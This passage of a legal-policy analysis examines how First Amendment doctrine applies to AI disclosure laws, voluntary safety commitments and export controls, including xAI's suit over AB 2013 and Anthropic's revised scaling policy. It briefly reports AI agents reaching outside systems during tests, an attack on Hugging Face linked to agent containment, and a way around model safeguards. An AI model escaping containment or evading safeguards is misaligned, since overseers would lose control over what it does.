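Thirty years later, the Court relied on Riley in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Justice Thomas, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that Zauderer did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. He found that the notice requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that California could inform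 women itself, through a publicity campaign or by posting the information on public property near the clinics.

California replied that it had already advertised the services and many eligible women had not enrolled. Thomas answered that the state had offered no evidence of this, and that a weak response would not prove that advertising could not work. He suggested that the women might not have wanted the services, or that the state might have spent too little on the campaign. He cited Playboy, where the government had lost for the same reason.

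A state can better defend a disclosure duty when it doesn't already know the facts. California knew about its own health services and could advertise them without the clinics' help, but it can't publish a developer's rules for testing an unreleased model unless somebody shares them. Thomas also wrote that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or uncontroversial factual disclosures about products.

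### X Corp. and reports on content moderation

California's Assembly Bill 587 required large social media companies to report how they handled categories of content that the legislature had chosen, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. X Corp., which runs X (formerly Twitter), sued. The trial judge upheld the law under Zauderer, but in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports.

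The judges accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. They objected that AB 587 made companies restate those policies in the state's categories, and so reveal their opinions on contested subjects. They also suggested milder duties. A company could say whether it moderated a category without having to define it, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals.

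AI legislation can avoid part of this problem by letting developers use their own terms. SB 53 partly does this by letting each developer set its own capability thresholds. But the legislature chose the category of catastrophic risk and defined it in detail, so a developer that considers such risks far-fetched could object that it has to discuss its product in the state's terms.

### xAI's suit over training data

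Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces from the ruling. They include:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
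- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- how they serve the system's intended purpose, and how and why the developer cleaned them;
- when the developer collected and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training.

California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013) took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers models released since 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence. It has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries.

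xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between AI models. A buyer might want to know, for instance, whether a developer trained a model on certain medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence the outputs of xAI's models, and cited a remark about bias in the legislative materials. Bernal noted that the remark came from a labour federation that supported the bill. The statute does not mention bias or regulate outputs.

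He was inclined to think the required facts uncontroversial, but he still didn't apply Zauderer. The Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertisements, and training data is a long way from a lawyer's fees. He applied Central Hudson instead. (By his account xAI itself had argued for Zauderer, presumably as a fallback.)

Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win under Central Hudson, but it had not shown that it was likely to. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, though evidence might later show that they helped little or that the law required more than it needed to. He noted that "consumer curiosity" is generally not a substantial interest, but California might still show that it had an interest beyond that.

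That caution gives xAI a good argument. Ashcroft also concerned a preliminary injunction, and the government had the burden of proof even at that early stage. If California likewise has to justify AB 2013 under Central Hudson, a lack of evidence should count against the state. xAI complains on appeal that Bernal relied on speculation about what California might later prove, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

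### The appeal and the climate ruling

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. It also compares AB 2013 with the reports in X Corp. California describes the summaries as "classic commercial speech" in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), because they help consumers compare products.

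Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, answers xAI's points in a brief joined by 28 scholars and groups. It notes that drug companies also have no economic motive to publish side effects, yet courts treat those warnings as commercial speech. It also reports that xAI compared training data to ingredients in its trade secret argument but resists the comparison with ingredient labels in its speech argument. Finally, it points out that the Ninth Circuit has already applied Zauderer to disclosures that did not correct misleading advertisements, including warnings about mobile phone radiation in a 2019 ruling. This is a strong reason to doubt Bernal's choice of Central Hudson.

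The parties also disagree about Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires drug companies to report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. xAI argues that reporting to a government differs from making a public statement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the public sees the information either way. xAI's distinction would help a developer who proposed agency reporting as a less restrictive alternative, but states could also use it to write future laws that are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

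Nine days before the hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two climate disclosure laws in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez (2026). SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report how climate change threatens their business. The judges were divided, and the majority did not treat all the duties alike.

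The majority let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It considered these figures factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the easier Zauderer test could apply. The challengers said the state could make its own estimates instead. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority rejected this alternative and credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8%.

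The majority applied strict scrutiny to a duty to report the emissions of suppliers and customers. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would often have to rely on industry averages, so state estimates or voluntary reports might work as well. The majority thus accepted state estimates as an alternative to this duty but not to the other. The two duties received different levels of scrutiny, but they also differed in the quality of the information that companies could add.

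SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. Companies' reports had to include predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputation, and judgments about how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority thought California could inform investors by encouraging voluntary disclosure, and could lower emissions by regulating them directly.

The judges who heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 seemed sceptical of the company and cited the drug-price and climate rulings (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). AB 2013 resembles the emissions reporting requirements that survived, since it covers a developer's own past choices. Most of the topics are factual, and describing a dataset's purpose is hardly an opinion on a public controversy. The panel appears not to have ruled by early December.

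*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad win for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois, though the people Transformer interviewed for the article thought California was more likely to win. Developers could still have room to sue after a California win if the Ninth Circuit applies the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*.

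xAI has also sued Colorado. That state's 2024 AI act combined disclosure with a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination by algorithms, so a dispute over it can involve rules of conduct as well as compelled speech.

### Where a safety framework fits

SB 53 requires several kinds of disclosure, and a court following Sanchez might not apply the same test to all of them. The likely tests below are inferences from that ruling.

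| Disclosure | Closest climate duty | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer secures its weights and uses outside assessors | A company's own emissions | Central Hudson or Zauderer |
| Incidents involving the developer's own systems | A company's own emissions | Central Hudson or Zauderer |
| Harm that a customer caused with the model | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Uncertain, since the developer may hold good records |
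| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | SB 261's climate-risk reports | Possibly strict scrutiny |

The last row is the most worrying for a state because a catastrophic risk assessment is a prediction on a subject where experts disagree. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit has refused to treat mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate as uncontroversial when scientists disputed the danger.

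California could answer that SB 261 was about how an outside problem might affect a company's business, whereas SB 53 is about what the company's own product might do to other people. That is much closer to an ordinary safety disclosure. A developer also writes its own assessment and can say that it found no serious risk, while a glyphosate seller would have had to print the state's warning. These differences are real, but the judges in Sanchez cared about forced predictions as well as forced wording, so the state should also prepare to defend the summaries under strict scrutiny.

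### Milder options than publishing a framework

If xAI or another developer challenges the duty to publish a safety framework, and the court is willing to consider alternatives, the developer could first propose confidential reporting to an agency. This could work better than publication if the state only wants to detect danger early, because the agency could read details that the developer would redact from a public document. But if the state also wants to inform customers, insurers and researchers, confidential reporting fails because they can't see the reports. The Ninth Circuit saw the same weakness in California's confidential reports on risks to children.

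A legislature that wants to keep a public disclosure duty should write down who needs the information and what they will do with it. SB 53 already lightens the duty by allowing redactions, though Sokhansanj notes that they may also undercut transparency. If the law let developers redact nearly everything, the state would have trouble explaining why the remainder had to be public.

The developer could then suggest that the government test models itself and publish the results, an approach that Riley and NIFLA might seem to support. A state laboratory could measure how much a released model helps with a cyberattack, perhaps more credibly than the developer could, so government testing is a serious alternative to requiring the developer to publish test results. But those tests would not show what result would make the developer delay its next model, or which employees can copy the weights, so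 they are a poor alternative to requiring the developer to publish its internal rules. To test a model before release, the state would also need access to it, which the developer would probably have to provide under another legal duty.

Consumer-fraud law, the other option in Riley, covers less. A prosecutor can use it against a company that claims to run safety tests it never ran, but a company that publishes nothing about safety has made no false claim. Relying on fraud law alone could therefore encourage companies to say nothing. Fraud law also mainly protects people who relied on a statement, and most victims of an attack would never have read one. A state that wants to justify its law as a remedy for misleading safety claims will need examples of such claims, because the judges in Sanchez found too little evidence for California's argument that companies had misled the public about their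 climate records.

A narrower disclosure duty may be the hardest alternative for the state to dismiss. Following the suggestion in X Corp., the state could require a developer to publish whatever safety policy it already has, in its own words, without telling it what the policy must cover. The public would still get most of the information from companies with detailed policies, and the duty would compel almost no new opinions. The state can reply that a careless company may have no policy to publish, and that readers can't compare companies that each choose different topics. It could support this reply by showing what developers left out before SB 53.

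California won on ordinary emissions partly because it had studies of what reporting achieves. There are no comparable studies of safety frameworks yet, but New York and Illinois could use California's first years under SB 53 to find out whether developers changed their precautions after having to publish them, and whether they might have done so anyway.

### Whether disclosure could replace a rule of conduct

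A developer facing a release ban would quote *Citizens United* and argue that the government should require disclosure instead. This argument is awkward for a company that has attacked disclosure laws, since an unconstitutional law can't serve as a less restrictive alternative. The company could say that it objects only to some disclosures, or that disclosure burdens it less than a ban would, but it would have to name a disclosure requirement it accepts.

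The majority in Sanchez named direct regulation of emissions as less restrictive than a climate report, although a limit on emissions could cost a company far more. Only the burden on speech counts, and a limit on emissions compels no speech. By the same reasoning, a state could require developers to secure their unreleased weights instead of requiring them to publish how they do so. A developer who defeats a disclosure law might therefore face a stricter rule of conduct. Whether a ban on releasing models would be less restrictive than disclosure depends on whether the ban itself burdens speech, which Salib and Paradis dispute.

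Disclosure can change a developer's conduct because other people act on what they read. Customers may avoid a developer with weak safeguards. An insurer can ask why one company tests for a danger that another ignores, and set premiums accordingly. An employee who sees the company break a published rule can report a specific violation. Journalists can use the documents too, as the Center for Investigative Reporting argues in *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* (Mother Jones). Victims can cite a published framework in court.

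Outside experts may notice problems that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. AI researchers and two policy groups argue in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions are in the training data, inflating the model's score. A reader who knows what the developer trained on has some chance of discovering that a safety test is contaminated.

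Customers probably put the least pressure on developers over the worst harms. The precaution in the earlier example costs $500 million a year and halves a 2% chance of a catastrophe. If the developer earns $10 billion a year in profit, disclosing that it lacks the precaution will persuade it to spend the money only if the disclosure would otherwise reduce that profit by more than 5%. A hospital may well leave a developer whose model leaks patient records. It has less reason to leave over a small risk of a pandemic, because its own choice of supplier barely changes that risk and most of the victims would be other people.

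Disclosure also does not stop a developer from following a weak policy that it has honestly published. If a company announces that it will release a model despite a known weapons risk, the announcement protects people only if someone else can act in time, and attackers can read it too. Incident reports arrive after the incident, and even SB 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger helps only if the authorities can still act.

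The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while SB 53 was in force and after OpenAI had published safety policies. A state could cite the attack as evidence that disclosure does not prevent every serious failure. Under strict scrutiny, the state would also have to show that a rule of conduct, such as a duty to isolate agents during dangerous tests, would have prevented more than disclosure did. It could ask experts to reconstruct the attack and identify which precautions would have stopped it, then check whether outsiders had reason, based on the company's published documents, to demand those precautions beforehand.

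## Voluntary safety commitments

A developer could also argue that the state doesn't need to impose a new duty, because the leading companies already voluntarily test their models and limit dangerous uses. The video-game industry made a similar argument in 2011 and won.

### The video-game precedent

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Seven U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, applied strict scrutiny and found that California could not prove that the games made children aggressive and had left violent books, cartoons and films alone. He also thought that the industry's voluntary rating system already gave parents most of the help the law promised.

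The Entertainment Software Rating Board, an industry body, rates video games by age, with M meaning 17 and older. A trade association encouraged shops to sell M-rated games to minors only with a parent's consent. Most publishers submitted their games for rating and most retailers refused to stock unrated ones, according to the trial court in *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Blagojevich*, an Illinois case about similar restrictions.

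The justices also had figures on how well stores enforced the ratings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sometimes sent "secret shoppers" to check, as the Mercatus Center explains. In 2009 the FTC reported that the games industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature-rated products from children. About 20% of under-17s could still buy M-rated games, and Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought this gap justified the law. Scalia replied that some gap is unavoidable, since one study had found that about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to underage buyers even though that was illegal. He wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced".

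Brown sets a harder test for the government than Ashcroft, which let the government win by proving that its law worked better than the alternative. Under Brown, the problem that remains after the voluntary effort must itself be serious enough to justify a law. A mandate that raised compliance from 80% to 85% might therefore fail even though it would be more effective than the voluntary effort.

But a percentage point can matter far more for AI than for video games. In the earlier liability example, cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1% was worth $1 billion a year. And when one shop in five sells M-rated games to minors, many children who try to buy one will still fail, whereas an attacker can choose a model from the one frontier developer in five that has no safeguards.

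Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts joined, gives states some support. Alito agreed that California's law was too imprecise, but he warned judges not to dismiss legislators' views on new technology too quickly.

### What AI companies have promised

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments, which include testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety. The commitments covered only future models more powerful than those already available, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a way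 to monitor compliance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body checks whether it respects them.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. This figure doesn't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because it counts companies with frameworks, not signatories that kept their promises.

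The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks;
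- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the accord. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

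| Commitment | Main promises | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Testing, information sharing, weight security, public reports | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published frameworks; no development or release if risks stay above the company's thresholds | The company | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Existing safeguards, regular risk reports, public goals | Staff and board, with a yearly outside review of procedure | Notice to the board if the breach is serious; public notice is optional |
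| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company hires | Nothing specified; Trump calls the accord "morally binding" |

### Scoring the 2023 pledges

Wang and her co-authors produced the closest equivalent to the FTC's figures. They broke the eight pledges into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each. A company scored 1 only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

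The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A state should be careful with these numbers. The FTC's shoppers tried to buy games, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for documents. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it, because describing the defences could help thieves and only one of the eight pledges promised public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The 17% therefore shows how little the public could verify, and is much weaker evidence of how easily someone could steal the weights.

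The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the pledges. Evidence comparable to that in Brown would require independent testers to ask models for dangerous help and record how often the promised safeguards blocked their requests. Auditors would also have to check safeguards that outsiders can't see.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. From its second version, the policy included an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

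Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

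- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

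If some competitors are close and careless, neither promise applies. A legislature would probably worry most about that situation.

The policy's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's announcement (2026) added three difficulties: the company's tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

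Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They first disliked the change but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. People also disagree about what the old promise meant. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one forum participant insisted that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did.

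On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists ways it fell short of its policy in the first year. For example, it finished one set of evaluations three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A state could point out that the company itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and then relaxed the rule. The company would answer that rushing evaluations makes them worse.

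### Pauses in 2026

Anthropic nevertheless delayed its models several times later in the year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that the time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei also lists an earlier delay of the Mythos model among choices that he says lost the company money or part of its lead.

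These decisions are good evidence that a developer may slow down without a law, but not that it will do so for as long as safety requires. In November Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. The company decides when each pause starts and ends, and outsiders can't count the occasions when it should have paused and didn't.

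The two remaining promises to delay may soon be tested. The Straits Times reports that METR, which Anthropic had allowed to assess it, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That rate seems close to the "highly capable" threshold, though METR may have used a different baseline.

### The state's argument

A state defending a mandate would quote the developers. Anthropic's policy says that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, perhaps through national regulation. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord that six companies signed says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation. These statements are evidence from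 people who know the industry, though they do not bind a rival that sues.

Promises might fail even when companies make them sincerely. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a model for six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay costs each $50 million if both wait. If only one waits, it loses $400 million because customers move to its rival. Each values the added safety at $200 million. Both would gain by waiting together, but neither will wait alone, and each is tempted to release without waiting and take the other's customers. A mandate covering both developers removes the problem.

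But a state law might not reach foreign rivals, in which case the developers it covers would still risk losing customers by waiting. The state would need to show that the law covers enough of the relevant competitors, or that the covered developers are far enough ahead of the others.

The state would also have to explain why weakening a voluntary commitment shows that it failed. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it ever had to pause, and kept its existing safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during tests. This is more direct evidence that voluntary precautions can fail, but it mainly concerns containing agents. Scalia wrote in Brown that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The record may be too ambiguous if it is consistent with both a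 failure of voluntary commitments and a prudent revision of them.

### Incentives short of a mandate

A developer would answer that nobody has given voluntary commitments a fair trial and that, as in Playboy, the state must show that a better version would fail too. Wang and colleagues found that much of the wording in the 2023 pledges was vague, that the same promises applied to companies with very different businesses, and that companies did not have to report what they had done. A developer could say that these are reasons to write better promises and have someone check them.

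Courts have suggested that sort of help before. In the appeal in Blagojevich in 2006, the Seventh Circuit told Illinois that it could have made parents more aware of the industry's ratings instead of restricting sexually explicit games. A state could support AI commitments in several ways:

- It could test models itself and publish how often each company's safeguards work, as the FTC did for shops.
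- It could buy AI services only from developers that keep an audited safety framework.
- It could offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits, to developers that follow such a framework.
- It could pay independent evaluators to compare companies' precautions.

The last option could address the collective action problem. Each of the two developers above would accept a promise that binds it only while the other keeps the same promise, provided somebody reliable checks. Anthropic has already made such a promise but lacks strong evidence about its competitors. Evaluators could supply that evidence, but the promise would still fail if one important competitor refused to take part.

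Whether purchasing and safe harbours would work depends on how much the state's request would cost developers. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and the developer makes a 20% profit on sales to the state. A $10 million contract would pay for the audit, but the $500 million precaution from the earlier liability example would require $2.5 billion in sales every year. A safe harbour could help, but it would be worth at most $200 million a year to the developer in that example, which is its expected liability. The safe harbour would also leave victims without compensation. Incentives are therefore a serious alternative to a duty to hire an auditor, but a weak alternative to a rule that could keep a valuable model off the market.

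The alternatives also have constitutional limits. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a funding condition to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. Purchasing terms are therefore safer if they cover only the models a state buys, rather than everything a developer publishes. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Court said officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the government disfavours. If a state obtained "voluntary" limits on outputs by threatening investigations, a court might treat them as regulation.

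A state could also reply that governments have repeatedly tried voluntary measures. Besides the pledges, the Seoul commitments and the accord, Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Court in *Playboy* did not say how many attempts are enough. But most of these attempts relied on public promises with few rewards or checks, so a state could dismiss another such promise much more easily than a scheme backed by money and independent testing.

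### Mandates that copy existing practice

States can reduce the burden of a mandate by requiring only what careful companies already do. California's SB 53 does this by requiring published frameworks. The accord's signatories have told the public that internal controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so they will find it hard to argue that a law requiring them is oppressive.

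The benefit may be small for the same reason. If five of six developers already publish a framework, the duty changes only the sixth's conduct. Under intermediate scrutiny this probably doesn't matter much, since the burden is light and the state would still achieve its goal less effectively without the law. Under strict scrutiny, a developer would quote Brown and call the sixth company a "modest gap". The state would need evidence that the sixth company is dangerous, or that the other five would stop publishing if they could.

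Anthropic's policy change seems to provide that second kind of evidence, but SB 53 would not have prevented the change. The statute lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and Anthropic published both on the day its new policy took effect. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy would not breach the statutory framework. California can still argue that SB 53 penalises a company for secretly breaking its current framework, which no voluntary scheme does, but not that the law stops a company from openly lowering its standards.

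Illinois may offer a better comparison because its audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, about a year after the accord's signatories are due to hire their own auditors. If those auditors are independent and companies fix what they find, a developer can argue that the mandate adds only cost. But the accord sends the auditor's findings to a committee of the company's board, while Illinois requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If voluntary auditors find serious problems in 2027 and the public learns of them only after an accident, Illinois will have a much stronger case for requiring publication.

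## Export controls on chips and model weights

Since October 2022, the federal government has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it restricted foreigners' access to two American models. A developer facing a safety mandate could propose export controls as an alternative. It would argue that the most capable attackers are abroad, and that the government can keep the technology from them without regulating what Americans build or say.

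### Controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter needs a licence to send them to certain countries or customers. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. It is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments,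 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The new rule requires a licence to export chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from the restricted countries. Nvidia's H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs permission (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

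The United States has loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January 2026, BIS reviews licence applications for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the US government has approved limited sales of the H200, but that Chinese officials discouraged the country's AI companies from buying it because they wanted to build demand for Chinese chips.

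### Controls on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued in the last week of the Biden administration, added export controls on the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold SB 53 uses. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule and removed the entry for model weights from its control list (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

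A developer who proposes weight controls is proposing a rule that BIS wrote, never enforced and then abolished. That history doesn't rule out weight controls as an alternative, since the alternative the Court accepted in *Playboy* was also untried.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department did this to Anthropic, ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

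A second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

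### What export controls miss

Export controls are meant to keep foreign governments and companies from using American technology against the United States, while a safety mandate is meant to prevent severe harm, whoever causes it. Someone in Ohio who wants to build a biological weapon can use an American model without exporting anything. BIS's rules also don't require a laboratory to contain its agents during a test, so they would have done little to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a company loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them.

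Chip controls could still protect Americans indirectly, because a foreign developer with fewer chips may take longer to build a dangerous model. Suppose an American developer finishes a model that could help an amateur make a weapon, and foreign developers match it and publish their weights four months later, or eight if chip controls slow them down. A safety mandate would keep the American model off the market. The table uses these invented figures to show how long an attacker in the United States would wait for the capability.

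| Policy | Months until the attacker can get the capability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Chip controls alone | 0 |
| Safety mandate alone | 4 |
| Both | 8 |

In this case, chip controls alone do not delay the attacker, who can use the American model. Combined with a mandate on release, they double the delay that the mandate provides. As long as American developers are ahead, chip controls therefore strengthen the case for a mandate but are a poor substitute for one.

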